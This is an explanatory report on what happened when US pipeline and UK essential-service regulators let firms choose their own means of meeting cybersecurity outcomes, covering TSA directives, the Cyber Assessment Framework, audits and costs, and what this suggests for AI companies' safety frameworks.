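# What happened when cybersecurity regulators let firms choose how to meet security outcomes, and what it predicts for AI safety frameworks

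## How security rules differ and how their results are measured

Governments use cybersecurity regulation to make organisations protect their computer systems and the data and services that depend on them. Healey (2026), in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*, traces it back at least to 1970, when the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation formalised how it examined banks' electronic data processing. It now covers every sector that the United States counts as critical infrastructure. Some regulators specify the controls, or safeguards, that a firm must install, while others state the security they want and let each firm write its own plan for reaching it. The results of this looser approach are relevant to AI because AI companies now write their own safety frameworks. These published documents set out which model capabilities a company treats as dangerous, how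 it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them.

### One requirement in three wordings

Almost every set of security rules covers access control, or who may log in to an important system and how they prove their identity. Regulators have written this requirement in very different ways.

A prescriptive rule names the security control that firms must use. For example, *Section 500.12* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations requires financial firms to use multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof, such as a code from an app) for everyone who enters any of their information systems. Firms with a limited exemption need it only for remote access, privileged accounts and some outside applications. A firm's chief information security officer may approve a substitute in writing if it is about as secure or more secure and the firm reviews it every year.

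Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the national technical authority, writes its access requirement as an outcome-based rule. *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* says an organisation must "robustly verify, authenticate and authorise access" to the systems behind its essential functions, but it names no control in that requirement. Specific controls appear in the indicators that assessors use. An organisation that requires a second authentication factor only from privileged users can normally rate no higher than "partially achieved". For "achieved", an assessor would expect a second factor from all users and a review of the user list at least every six months. The NCSC tells assessors to treat these indicators as aids to expert judgement and to accept other measures that do the same job.

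The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security, requires operators to write a security plan. Under the TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), an operator describes how it will prevent unauthorised access to its critical systems, gets the agency's approval and must then follow the plan. The plan must include a schedule for password resets, and either multi-factor authentication or other controls that reduce the risk as much. The version that took effect in May 2025 keeps both the plan and the access requirement, according to *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by the industrial security company Dragos. Coglianese and Lazer named this type of rule in *Management-Based Regulation*. It directs firms to plan for a public goal and leaves them flexibility in how they reach it.

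A rule is risk-based when what a firm must protect, and how strongly, depends on the firm's own assessment of its risks. Any of the other types of rule can also be risk-based. For example, the pipeline directive lets operators choose how to rank software patches by urgency, but they must prioritize patches for flaws that a federal agency lists as already exploited.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts all such rules by two distinctions. A rule about means commands an action, while a rule about ends commands a result. Either kind can be "micro", aimed at one cause of the problem, or "macro", aimed at the problem as a whole. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 study of safety rules for hazardous industries, fills in the four combinations:

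- Micro-means: install a particular type of valve. This is the prescriptive rule.
- Micro-ends: keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level. The usual label is "performance-based".
- Macro-means: analyse your risks, then set up and run a safety programme. This is the management-based rule.
- Macro-ends: keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. General duties and liability for harm belong here.

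New York's authentication rule is a micro-means rule, and the pipeline directive consists mostly of macro-means rules. The British wording requires organisations to achieve an end, but an assessor judges whether they have achieved it, without an instrument to measure it.

In everyday use, "performance-based" covers macro-means rules as well as micro-ends ones, as the National Academies point out, and the TSA applies the term to its own directive. Dempsey (2022), in *Cybersecurity Regulation*, objects that a rule is performance-based only if someone can measure the performance. He compares the directive with the US rule on child-resistant medicine caps, which requires a cap to keep out 85 percent of a group of 200 children, aged 42 to 51 months, for at least five minutes. That rule contains 13 pages on how to conduct the test and no advice on how to design a cap. An equivalent security rule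 would have to set the share of attackers that a firm must keep out, and no regulator seems ready to write one. Dempsey considers the demand to prevent unauthorised access closer to a prediction than a measurement. No firm could meet that demand if it were taken literally to cover every attacker, however skilled.

Healey (2023), in *Which Cyber Regulations Fit Which Sectors?*, agrees that measurable outcomes are rare in this field. His main example of one is a 2003 requirement that certain major financial firms recover within two hours of a disruption. He also classes an earlier pipeline rule, which gave operators 15 days to install the most critical patches, as one of the most performance-based cyber rules ever. Dempsey, however, counts the rule's deadlines among its most prescriptive parts. Dempsey's reading fits the definitions better, because installing a patch is an action, while the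 result the regulator wants is that nobody breaks in through the flaw.

### Four decisions inside "self-governance"

A regulator that lets firms govern themselves can leave them one or more of four decisions: what the rule covers, how much security is enough, which controls to use, and whether the firm has met the requirement. The access rules above differ in which of these decisions they leave to firms.

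| Decision | New York Codes, Rules and Regulations | NCSC | TSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered | The state: all information systems | The organisation works out which systems support its essential functions | The operator lists its critical systems; the agency can add to the list |
| How much is enough | The state: a second factor for every user, with limited exceptions | The oversight body for the sector sets a target | The operator proposes a level in its plan; the agency approves it |
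| Which controls | The state, unless the firm's security chief approves an equivalent | The organisation | The operator, subject to the agency's approval |
| Whether the requirement has been met | The firm certifies; the state can examine it | The organisation itself or an outside assessor | The operator assesses at least a third of its plan each year and reports; the agency inspects |

The last row does not follow from the others. New York makes most of the choices for firms but still has them certify their own compliance each year, as Data Protection Report's *NY DFS's New MFA Guidance* (2026) explains.

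A strict list of required controls can fail badly when checking is lenient. *Enforcement of Cybersecurity Regulations* (Dempsey, 2023) describes how the US Defense Department wrote such a list into contracts from 2016. Contractors had little say over which controls they needed, but they certified for themselves that they complied or had a plan to comply. The list required multi-factor authentication, yet when the department's inspector general examined ten contractors for a 2019 report, seven did not enforce it.

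A favorable outside assessment doesn't prove that a firm is secure. A 2011 order from the Federal Trade Commission required Twitter to undergo an independent assessment every two years. The assessment for 2019 to 2021 found that its security met or exceeded the order's requirements, although attackers had breached the company in 2020. Its former security chief later alleged that more than half of the staff still had privileged access, the same flaw that had led to the original complaint.

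### Arguments for and against flexibility

Michael Daniel (2023), a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *How to Bake Cybersecurity Regulations* that rules should be flexible because security methods change quickly. He writes that security experts have known since the early 2000s that a password alone is too weak, so a rule can safely require something stronger, but the way to provide it keeps changing. A code sent by text message was still a reasonable second factor in 2023, though attackers were learning to get around it and the most advanced systems had dropped passwords altogether. A rule that specified text messages would have required firms to keep using a weakening defence.

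Thaw argues in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* that private organisations have the best information about threats and defences. He concludes that legislatures should deliberately build "regulatory capture", the influence of regulated firms over their own rules, into rulemaking. His proposal would require the public to accept what most writers on regulation consider a failure.

Healey complains that checklists produce more paperwork than security. The blank template for a security plan under FedRAMP, the US programme for cloud suppliers to government, is more than 50 pages long. But he does not dismiss checklists entirely, because one security chief told him that people in the role want specific rules, even if their companies may not. The rules give them something to point to when an investigator asks whether they did enough.

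But a firm that chooses its own level of protection will tend to base that choice on its own losses. A long pipeline shutdown could cause fuel shortages across an economy, and the operator would pay for only part of the damage. Liability often fails to correct this, according to the National Academies, because firms assume they will not have an accident, and because bankruptcy and insurance cap what they would pay if they did. Daniel, who favours flexible rules, finds the same weakness among software makers, who have less reason to spend money on preventing flaws in their products because they bear little or no liability for them.

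Enforcement is also harder. The Defense Department once told contractors to correct flaws "in a timely manner". Under that wording, Healey points out, a company could fix a flaw within a month and then be punished for not fixing it within a week. Dempsey notes that a firm appears to be achieving the required outcome until an attack succeeds, at which point it plainly is not. Firms that write their own security plans may also be tempted to play down their weaknesses and promise only cheap measures.

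Coglianese adds examples from outside computing in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). Volkswagen evaded US emissions limits for seven years. Makers of medicine bottles met the early standard for child resistance with caps that were also too hard for adults, who left the bottles open in frustration. Coglianese considers the supposed superiority of flexible rules over prescriptive ones "largely theoretical, even conjectural", because so little evidence exists on how flexible rules work in practice, but he does not conclude that they are worse.

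Dempsey thinks regulators should match each type of rule to a part of the problem instead of choosing between the types. His model is the physical safety of pipelines. All steel pipe corrodes and engineers know how to stop it, so the US pipeline safety regulator prescribes cathodic protection, a low electric current applied to the pipe. Too much pressure can burst a pipe, but many combinations of steel and wall thickness will prevent that, so the regulator gives a formula for the maximum safe pressure and leaves the design to the operator. The danger from farmers' ploughs and builders' diggers depends on where the pipe runs, so each operator has to write and follow its own damage-prevention programme.

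In cybersecurity, the equivalent of cathodic protection might be locking an account after five failed logins, a control that Dempsey accepts regulators prescribing. Much of the rest would stay management-based because there is nothing to measure. The mix of rules also depends on the abilities of firms and regulators. Small firms may lack the staff to analyse their own risks, and an agency without expert reviewers cannot tell whether a well-written plan is a good one.

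### Breach counts, audit findings and costs

Evidence on how these rules perform comes mainly in three forms. The most direct is the breach rate, the number of security incidents per firm per year. It covers only incidents that someone detected and had a duty to report, so it can change even when the underlying danger does not. For instance, New York's amended notification duties took effect on 1 December 2023, including a 24-hour notice of extortion payments, according to the law firm Orrick (2023). Reports from before and after that date therefore reflect different duties.

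Reported breaches can rise even when actual break-ins fall. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 hypothetical firms, and attackers break into 40 of them in one year. Because the firms monitor their networks poorly, they notice only 20 of the intrusions. They must report an intrusion only if it interrupts service, which 10 of the 20 do, so the public record shows 10 breaches. The regulator then requires firms to tighten their logins, monitor their networks better and report stolen data as well as interruptions. The next year there are 30 intrusions, of which firms notice 24 and must report 18. Actual break-ins have fallen by a quarter, but the reported breach rate has risen from 0.10 to 0.18 per firm. The wider reporting duty explains only part of the rise. If firms still had to report only half of the intrusions they noticed, the count would have risen to 12 because they noticed more of them.

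The same arithmetic rewards neglect. Dempsey observes that the less a firm knows about its own security, the less it will have to report.

Audit findings are the gaps an assessor records between requirement and practice. An assessor can record them whether or not a firm has been attacked, but they can change when the requirement changes. New York's authentication rule widened on 1 November 2025 to cover anyone who enters a firm's systems, with limited exceptions, so a firm that had asked only some users for a second factor could acquire a finding that day without having changed anything. Some requirements also rose for English health bodies when their security self-assessment moved to the NCSC's framework. NHS Digital's *Principle B2 Identity and access control* describes the checks on new users' identities as "an increase in requirements" for organisations making the move in 2025–26.

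Comparing findings between regulators is harder still, because their lists of controls differ so much in length. Dempsey counted 36 controls in the 2022 pipeline directive and 26 in a Federal Trade Commission rule, against 110 in the catalogue for defence contractors. A longer list gives an auditor more possible failings to find. An auditor can also confirm that a firm has an access policy without learning whether the policy keeps intruders out. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes such measures as attributes of a system rather than outcomes. It concludes that even a perfect set of them would "only vaguely suggest a probability of compromise".

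Cost figures are the weakest of the three. In 2023 representatives of the finance industry told the White House that senior security staff spent 30 percent to more than 50 percent of their time on regulatory compliance, a figure that Healey cites. It comes from the industry that has to follow the rules, and it measures time, not money. It also does not separate paperwork from work that adds security, such as a risk assessment that a firm may have needed anyway.

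The cost of a rule is the difference between what a firm spends and what it would have spent without the rule, and nobody observes the second amount. Suppose a utility pays $2 million for multi-factor authentication but would have paid $1.5 million anyway under pressure from its insurer. The rule cost it $500,000 plus the cost of the paperwork, but its accounts will show $2 million.

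## US pipelines: a checklist replaced by company-written plans

The clearest switch from a checklist to an outcome-based rule was in American oil and gas pipelines. In July 2021 the TSA gave the operators of the country's most important pipelines a list of security measures to put in place. A year later it told them to write their own plans for reaching stated outcomes.

### Voluntary guidelines and the Colonial attack

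The federal government did not regulate pipeline cybersecurity before May 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022). In 2007, Congress had told the TSA to write pipeline security rules if the agency judged them appropriate. The TSA instead published voluntary guidelines and visited operators' headquarters for voluntary reviews. In these reviews, staff work through 150 questions on topics such as physical security, training and emergency communications, according to a filing to the White House budget office (TSA, 2026).

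The TSA had few people for this work. Kimberly Denbow of the American Gas Association told Congress that the agency cut its pipeline security branch from 14 posts to one in about 2012 (in Gorman and Lorincz, *Impacts of Emergency Authority Cybersecurity Regulations on the Transportation Sector*, 2024). In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the TSA had no process for deciding when to update its guidelines and that its method of assessing risks needed updating. The TSA also did not track how many operators adopted the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). As a result, there is no baseline to compare with either of the mandatory rules that followed.

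In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for a week, and drivers in parts of the eastern United States lined up for scarce gasoline. Later that month the TSA issued its first mandatory directive. Operators had to name a cybersecurity coordinator available to officials at any hour, compare their practices with the guidelines, and report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which, like the TSA, is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

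### The checklist of July 2021

The second directive contained the checklist. The TSA classed its text as sensitive and did not publish it, but people who had seen it described parts of it for CSO's *TSA issues second cybersecurity directive for pipeline companies* (2021). It required operators to change all passwords and set requirements for multi-factor authentication, antivirus protection, network separation, and macros, the small programs that can run inside Microsoft documents. Deadlines ranged from 60 to 365 days. Operators also had to have a third party review their network design every year, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023).

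Trade associations objected from the start that the TSA had not consulted operators enough and had ignored the differences between their systems. Their main technical complaint concerned operational technology, the computers that control valves, pumps and other physical equipment. Critics quoted in SecurityWeek's *Updated TSA Pipeline Cybersecurity Requirements Offer More Flexibility* thought some measures came from office computing and could cause disruptions or safety problems on control systems. Resetting every password within a short time is routine in an office but much harder across thousands of industrial devices, some at remote sites.

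The directive let operators propose an alternative to any measure, separately for each segment of pipeline, and the TSA would decide whether to accept it. The agency received more than 380 requests, or nearly four for each of the roughly 100 operators under the directive, and called the number unprecedented. Yet the TSA reported that no operator had notified it of a disruption caused by the checklist.

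The requests are good evidence that operators found the checklist a poor fit, but their number does not show how many had merit. Some operators may have wanted an alternative because it was cheaper. The absence of disruptions is weak evidence that the checklist was safe, because operators could request an alternative to any measure they expected to cause an outage and so may never have made the most dangerous changes. Denbow called the first version "a textbook case study of what a regulator should not do" and said that it made pipelines more vulnerable, but her testimony gives no example of a pipeline that it harmed.

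The requests also overwhelmed the TSA's cybersecurity staff, according to Politico reporting cited by SecurityWeek. The checklist had turned into hundreds of separate negotiations, although giving every firm the same demands is supposed to make a checklist easy to administer. The TSA revised the deadlines for patching office systems in December 2021, held technical meetings with operators, and then rewrote the directive. Citing discussions with the industry, Gorman and Lorincz told Congress that the first approach had been too prescriptive and had hindered companies in responding to new threats. The checklist had been in force for only a year, and the TSA has not presented any measurement of how well it worked.

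### From stated outcomes to an approved plan

The new directive took effect on 27 July 2022. TSA (2022) listed four outcomes that operators had to achieve:

- Control systems can keep operating safely if an attacker gets into the office network, and the reverse.
- Nobody gains unauthorised access to critical systems.
- Continuous monitoring detects threats, and the operator corrects anomalies that affect critical systems.
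- Critical systems receive security patches in good time, in an order that reflects the risk.

An operator starts by listing its critical systems, meaning those whose compromise could disrupt its operations. TSA can add to the list, but the operator strongly influences which systems are on it. In the 2024 version, TSA defines a disruption as a departure from "business critical functions", and the operator determines what capacity those functions need. TSA wrote that it did not intend the new term to change which systems count as critical.

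The operator then writes a Cybersecurity Implementation Plan, which describes the measures it will use to reach each outcome and when they will be in place. In 2022 operators had 90 days to submit one. The directive lists what the plan must cover. To show that its networks are separate, for example, an operator must list every external connection to its control systems, divide its systems into zones, and explain how it stops unauthorised traffic between them.

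Some requirements from the old checklist survive, but operators choose how to meet them. For example, they must still be able to stop unauthorised macros from running. The password rule changed more. The 2021 directive required a complete reset on control systems, according to Ron Fabela of the security company SynSaber. The 2022 version requires a schedule of resets. Under the 2024 text, operators must also document how they will protect any component whose password they will not reset on schedule, and when that protection will be in place.

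The TSA reviews each plan and either approves it or sends it back. The old checklist continued to bind an operator until the TSA approved its plan (Pipeline & Gas Journal, 2022), so no operator was without binding requirements during the change. This also gave operators a reason to settle with the agency quickly, because they had called the old rules unworkable. The weakness, Fabela pointed out, was that operators had a deadline for submitting plans but the TSA had none for approving them. While it waited, a company had to spend money on measures that its own plan might soon make unnecessary.

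Once the TSA approves a plan, it is in effect a checklist for that one company, and inspectors check whether the company is following it and keeping to its schedule. In its 2026 filing, the TSA argues that this removes subjectivity from inspections because both sides have agreed on the standard beforehand. The argument has some merit, since a plan can commit a firm to installing urgent patches within a stated number of days, which avoids the guesswork that vague deadlines caused for defence contractors. Inspectors can ask for technical evidence as well as policy documents, including firewall rules, log files and up to 24 hours of recorded network traffic.

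A plan can become outdated, which was one of the complaints about the checklist. An operator that makes a change lasting 45 days or more must ask the TSA to amend its plan no later than 50 days after the change takes effect. The operator can therefore make the change before the TSA responds, but it risks a refusal. The TSA may approve the amendment if the amended plan still provides the level of security that the directive requires. Denbow complained that waiting for the TSA to approve changes forces companies to reorder their security work.

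The system includes two more documents. One is an incident response plan, which sets out how the operator would contain an attack, isolate its control systems and restore its backups. The operator has to test at least two of the plan's objectives in an exercise every year. The TSA can ask to see the plan but does not approve it.

The third document, the Cybersecurity Assessment Plan, explains how the operator will test whether its measures work, through audits, attempts to break in and reviews of network design. The operator submits a new version for approval every year and reports the results of the past year's tests.

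The switch weakened independent checking. The 2021 checklist required a third party to review the network design every year, while the 2024 directive requires a review only every two years and does not specify that an outsider must do it. The TSA's inspectors remain independent, but much of what they learn about whether the measures work comes from tests the operator arranged.

In other respects the two rules were more alike than their labels suggest. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, told SecurityWeek that the TSA had approved an alternative for one of North America's largest pipeline operators a few months before the rewrite. The operator added a layer of access controls over more than 5,000 existing industrial devices at over 750 sites, without having to replace them. Greatwood had an interest in the story because Xage sells such products, but his account shows an operator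 choosing its own means under the checklist. From July 2022 operators no longer had to ask for an exception to do this, though they still needed the TSA's approval.

### A hundred plans and three thousand

Companies had a 90-day deadline, but writing an acceptable plan took longer. Between 2021 and 2023, first submissions often went through several rounds of revision because companies misunderstood the requirements or how much detail the TSA wanted. Agency staff worked through the problems with each operator individually. The TSA learned of these difficulties from interviews with three companies, so the filing does not show how common they were or how long the average approval took.

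By November 2024, according to Gorman and Lorincz, the TSA had approved every pipeline operator's implementation plan. It had finished its first round of inspections that May, about 22 months after the directive took effect. By late October, it had approved 99 percent of assessment plans for pipelines, compared with 45 percent for railways, which came under a similar directive later. All covered pipeline operators now have both plans approved.

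The approvals show that the TSA could run the system, but they are little evidence that the plans are good. Outsiders cannot judge the plans themselves, because the agency treats them as sensitive and does not publish them. It has not released its inspection results either.

The small number of pipeline firms made reviewing their plans more manageable. The TSA estimates that reviewing an implementation plan takes a manager and an analyst a combined 32 hours, or 3,200 hours a year for 100 operators. The queue was much longer under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a separate programme in which high-risk chemical plants wrote security plans to meet federal performance standards and DHS had to approve each one. In April 2013 the Government Accountability Office estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,120 waiting plans. At 32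 hours each, they would take almost 100,000 hours. The department later sped up its reviews, but Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, which ended the department's power to enforce the plans. Hackers also broke into the online system that held the plants' security plans and lists of weaknesses. According to Denbow, they had access for several days before CISA noticed.

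### Eight hundred hours a year

The TSA has estimated how much staff time operators need to keep their documents up to date. The yearly figures are as follows.

| Task | Earlier estimate, hours per operator | Current estimate, hours per operator | Hours for 100 operators | Cost for 100 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation plan | 400 | 400 | 40,000 | $3.46 million |
| Incident response plan | 80 | 80 | 8,000 | $0.96 million |
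| Assessment plan and report | 40 | 160 | 16,000 | $1.56 million |
| Compliance records | 80 | 160 | 16,000 | $1.56 million |
| Total | 600 | 800 | 80,000 | $7.54 million |

After interviewing the three companies, the TSA quadrupled its estimate of the time needed for the assessment plan and report and doubled its estimate for keeping records. Both tasks involve proving that security measures exist and work. The agency had not underestimated the time for updating the implementation plan, which the companies put at two weeks' work for a manager and four analysts.

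On these figures, an operator spends about $75,000 a year on paperwork. That is a small sum for these companies, since the 100 operators carry 85 percent of the oil and gas moved through American pipelines. But the estimate leaves out the work of initially drafting and revising the plans, and the cost of the security measures themselves. The TSA also acknowledges that the effort varied greatly between operators, because some started with much better security than others. There is no equivalent figure for the 2021 checklist and its 380 requests, so nobody can say whether the switch saved operators money.

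For each operator, the agency expects to spend 32 hours a year on the implementation plan, four on the assessment plan and 48 on an inspection by two people. The total is 84 hours, about a tenth of the time the operator spends.

### What auditors found

The most critical official review, a September 2023 audit by the department's inspector general (OIG-23-57), covers the directives that the TSA issued in 2021 and predates any results from the new system. DHS OIG (2023) concluded that the directives should strengthen pipeline security if operators carried them out, but that the TSA had not ensured that every operator did so on time. According to HSToday's summary, several critical operators had failed to meet at least one requirement of the July 2021 checklist.

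The audit also found weaknesses at the TSA. The agency had sent operators warning notices and agreed on action plans with them, but it had no standard procedure or formal system for following up and could not easily say which requirements remained unmet. The inspector general recommended that the TSA create a tracking system, inspect again to confirm that operators had fixed their weaknesses, and turn the directives into a permanent regulation. The TSA agreed to all three recommendations.

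These findings are about the checklist, so they can't show that company-written plans led to poor compliance. If anything, they show that a prescriptive rule did not guarantee compliance either. The tracking problem may matter more under the newer directive, because an agency that struggled to record who had met one common list now has to track about 100 different plans, each with its own schedule.

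In January 2024, GAO reported that federal agencies had not determined how far the transport sector had adopted leading practices against ransomware, and it recommended that DHS find out. The finding covers the whole sector, including railways and aviation, so it is not specific to pipelines. But by then, more than two and a half years after the attack on Colonial, the TSA had already approved or was reviewing detailed plans from every major pipeline operator.

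Comparing incident numbers under the checklist and under the company-written plans would be the most direct test. The government has at least some of these numbers, because pipeline operators have had to report incidents to CISA since May 2021. But neither the TSA's 2026 filing nor its 2024 testimony gives a count, and the agency says it will not publish any information it collects under the plan-based directive. A comparison would be difficult even with the full records. Operators had no duty to report before the Colonial attack, the checklist was in force for only 12 months, and the TSA changed the definition of a reportable incident in the middle of that period, in December 2021. With about 100 operators, a difference of a few serious attacks between years could also be chance.

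### The unfinished permanent rule

The plan-based system still rests on emergency directives, which the TSA can issue without public comment or a cost analysis and which lapse after a year unless it renews them. Denbow argued that this suits neither side. Gas utilities plan investments over several years and must justify the spending to state regulators, but each new version of the directive can change what they have to do.

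TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, a proposed rule from November 2024, would make the requirements permanent and extend them across surface transport. It would cover about 115 pipeline operators, 73 freight railways, and 34 passenger railways and transit agencies. It would also cover 71 bus companies, which would mainly have to report incidents. At the time of the inspector general's audit, TSA aimed to publish the final rule between July and September 2024, according to HSToday. It had not done so by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, which says the Trump administration's orders to reduce regulation could delay the rule or narrow its scope.

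The TSA estimates the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years across all the industries. Split evenly, that would be about $730,000 a year per company, nearly ten times the current paperwork estimate for a pipeline operator. The comparison is rough, because the two figures measure different things and bus companies would have much less to do than an even split implies. Still, it suggests that an estimate of paperwork alone can leave out much of the cost.

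The proposal would keep the company-written plan and its approval by the TSA, and add a yearly company-wide security evaluation, in which any outside assessors would have to be independent. It would also bring back some prescriptive rules. Denbow welcomed most of the proposal but objected to detailed new requirements on corporate governance, suppliers and staff training, some of which she called unachievable. She said the TSA could have avoided the problem by holding technical meetings with operators, like those that led it to abandon the checklist in 2022.

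## Britain: essential services and government departments under one outcome framework

Since 2018 British regulators have used an outcome-based framework for the companies and public bodies that run essential services such as water and electricity, and since 2023 the Cabinet Office has used the same framework for central government. Neither group switched cleanly from a checklist. Operators of essential services had no common cybersecurity law before 2018, though many followed data protection law and industry standards. Government departments had graded themselves against a set of minimum measures.

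### A broad duty and twelve regulators

The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations came into force on 10 May 2018 and put an EU directive into British law. They require organisations to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to secure the systems behind their services, and to report serious incidents to a regulator within 72 hours. The regulations cover transport, energy, drinking water, health and digital infrastructure, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services. They exclude banks because the government judged existing financial rules to be at least equivalent.

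The law sets thresholds that decide which organisations count as operators of essential services. The UK government's *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, published in 2022, counted 436 operators and 169 digital providers. Coverage of digital providers was incomplete because they have to work out for themselves that the law applies to them and then register. The Information Commissioner, who regulates them, thought as many as 1,200 might qualify.

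Twelve regulators, most of them responsible for a single sector or a single nation of the UK, publish guidance on what is appropriate and proportionate. They can inspect an organisation, order it to correct failures and fine it up to £17 million. The regulator sets a target level of security and assesses the operator against it. Unlike American pipeline companies, British operators don't have to get a security plan approved in advance.

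### How an assessor rates one outcome

Most of these regulators set and check their targets with the Cyber Assessment Framework, which the NCSC wrote for the purpose. Ten of the twelve used it in 2022. The health department and the Scottish Government had chosen alternatives. The framework has four objectives:

- Managing security risk, which includes knowing which systems matter, who is responsible for them and what risks come from suppliers.
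- Protecting against cyber attack, through access control, secure system design, data protection and staff training.
- Detecting cyber security events, through monitoring and the search for intruders that alarms have missed.
- Minimising the impact of incidents, through response plans, recovery and learning from what went wrong.

Each objective divides into principles, and each principle into "contributing outcomes", which are the units that assessors rate. There were 39 contributing outcomes at the time of the 2022 review, and version 4.0 has 41. Under each outcome the NCSC lists indicators of good practice in columns headed "not achieved", "achieved" and, for many outcomes, "partially achieved". An organisation is normally rated "not achieved" if any statement in that column is true of it. To earn a higher rating, it normally has to satisfy every statement in the column for that rating.

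Suppose staff at one of a water company's treatment works share a login to the control system, so nobody can tell who changed a setting. The assessor would rate the outcome on verifying users "not achieved", even though everyone in the head office uses a second authentication factor. If the company then gave each person an account, required a second factor from administrators and reviewed its list of users once a year, it should reach "partially achieved". To reach "achieved", it would still have to require the second factor from every user and review the list twice a year.

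Suppose, though, that the company's older control panels can't handle a second factor, so it puts them behind a gateway that requires one. The indicators don't describe this arrangement, but the assessor can accept it if it does the same job.

A rating passes or fails only against a target profile, which lists the minimum rating for each outcome. If the minimum for verifying users is "partially achieved", the water company met its target before it bought the gateway. If the minimum were higher, its earlier controls would have fallen short, and the company would have had to close the gap. The regulator chooses the profile, which gives the open phrase "appropriate and proportionate" a definite meaning, and the operator chooses how to achieve the outcomes.

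How much freedom that gives operators depends on how literally assessors read the indicators. In the UK government survey, 39 operators suggested improvements to the framework. Of these, 23 percent wanted it to be less specific and more holistic, while others wanted more specific requirements. Some complained about the time they had spent "unpicking" it. Still, 84 percent of operators used the framework, and nearly half of those users called it very or extremely useful for managing risk.

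### Eighty-two replies and no comparison group

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), then in charge of the regulations, ran the 2022 review. It sent separate voluntary online surveys to operators and digital providers through the regulators. Of the 605 organisations, 82 (14 percent) replied. They were 68 operators and 14 digital providers, down from 117 and 21 in the first review two years earlier. DCMS also questioned the regulators and the NCSC, all of whom answered.

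DCMS conceded that it could not guarantee a representative sample. Organisations that take security seriously were probably more likely to fill in the survey. Some respondents may also have hesitated to tell a ministry that they had done little, although only the review team saw individual answers. Both effects would make the regulations look more effective than they were.

The review had no estimate of what would have happened without the regulations. Nobody had a baseline count of incidents at these organisations, because before 2018 no central body could require them to report any. DCMS also ruled out a comparison with other countries, since their rules and definitions of an incident differ too much. DCMS instead compared the survey answers with those from 2020, but the two surveys had different respondents.

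Operators' accounts suggest that the regulations were not the only cause of improvement. About 85 percent said they had already been strengthening their security before 2018, and 88 percent said they already had policies or processes for managing security risks. Regulators told the UK government that progress would continue without the regulations, but much more slowly. This evidence shows, at most, that the regulations sped up work already under way.

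In a separate 2021 survey, only 33 percent of British businesses had a formal policy on cyber risk. DCMS took the higher rate among the operators in its sample as a sign that the regulations were working. But 65 of those 68 operators were large organisations, and most of them had such policies before the law existed.

### Board support, improvement plans and enforcement

Seventy-one percent of operators reported more support for cybersecurity from their boards, and regulators had noticed the same change. Seventy-nine percent said they had introduced or strengthened security policies because of the regulations. A law with large fines could plausibly get directors' attention, but the survey could not test whether that attention kept any intruders out.

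Digital providers reported less change, with only 31 percent mentioning more support from their boards. Under the law, their regulator supervises them reactively, and they do not have to submit evidence through regular assessments as operators do. The difference in results fits the idea that a flexible duty has more effect when somebody checks compliance. But DCMS suggested that digital companies might have started from a higher level, and only 13 answered the question, so a single reply moves the result by almost eight percentage points.

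The improvement plans are firmer evidence than the survey, because they come from regulators' work across all operators, not just those who volunteered to respond. When an assessment finds gaps, the operator receives a plan to close them, which might include replacing outdated systems. According to the UK government, 61 operators, or 14 percent of the total, confirmed that they had put such plans in place. Elsewhere, the review puts the number of operators known to have received a plan at 67.

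These plans show that the framework exposed weaknesses that regulators thought worth correcting, but not how common such weaknesses were or how many operators had finished the planned work. A regulator that rarely assesses its operators will find few gaps, and the frequency of assessments varied between sectors. Five regulators told DCMS that they lacked the right tools for the job, partly because of shortages of skilled staff.

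Regulators hardly used their formal powers. By 2022 none had imposed a penalty, and only two had confirmed taking any enforcement action. DCMS heard of cases where action was merited but the regulator took none. Some regulators were unsure of the grounds for enforcement, a familiar difficulty with duties this broad. The law's designers also intended a collaborative relationship, with penalties as a last resort.

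Of the operators who answered, 49 percent said enforcement had not prompted them to make any improvements. Most operators had never seen the enforcement regime used, and DCMS thought it was too early to judge, so this figure does not prove that penalties don't work.

A shortage of money and expertise may have held operators back more than too little fear of enforcement. Forty-two percent said they lacked the skills and capacity to meet their obligations. Only 9 percent had the resources to manage risks from both their direct suppliers and companies further up the supply chain. Such shortages matter more when an organisation has to choose its own measures.

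### More spending than forecast

The government forecast the cost of the regulations before they took effect. DCMS revised the figures in 2022, partly based on what organisations had told it. The main yearly costs across all organisations, in 2016 prices, were as follows.

| Type of cost | 2018 forecast | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Added security spending | £40.6 million | £101.1 million |
| Compliance work, such as completing assessments | £0.24 million | £1.16 million |
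| Running the regulators | £4.1 million | £4.4 million |

Added security spending came to about £167,000 a year for each organisation, two and a half times the forecast. Some of the excess over the forecast arose because the UK government had treated operators' spending on equipment and software as a one-off cost. Operators said they expected to keep paying it, so DCMS now counts it every year. Spending also varied widely by sector. The averages for staff, equipment and outside services add up to roughly £378,000 a year for water operators and £109,000 for health organisations.

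Higher spending may mean that the regulations were a bigger burden than promised, or that they succeeded in getting operators to find more to fix than anyone expected. DCMS acknowledged that the money was not necessarily well spent, but thought that spending to improve a rating under the Cyber Assessment Framework was unlikely to be mere compliance, because the framework looks at meaningful improvements. In reasoning this way, DCMS assumed what the review was supposed to find out.

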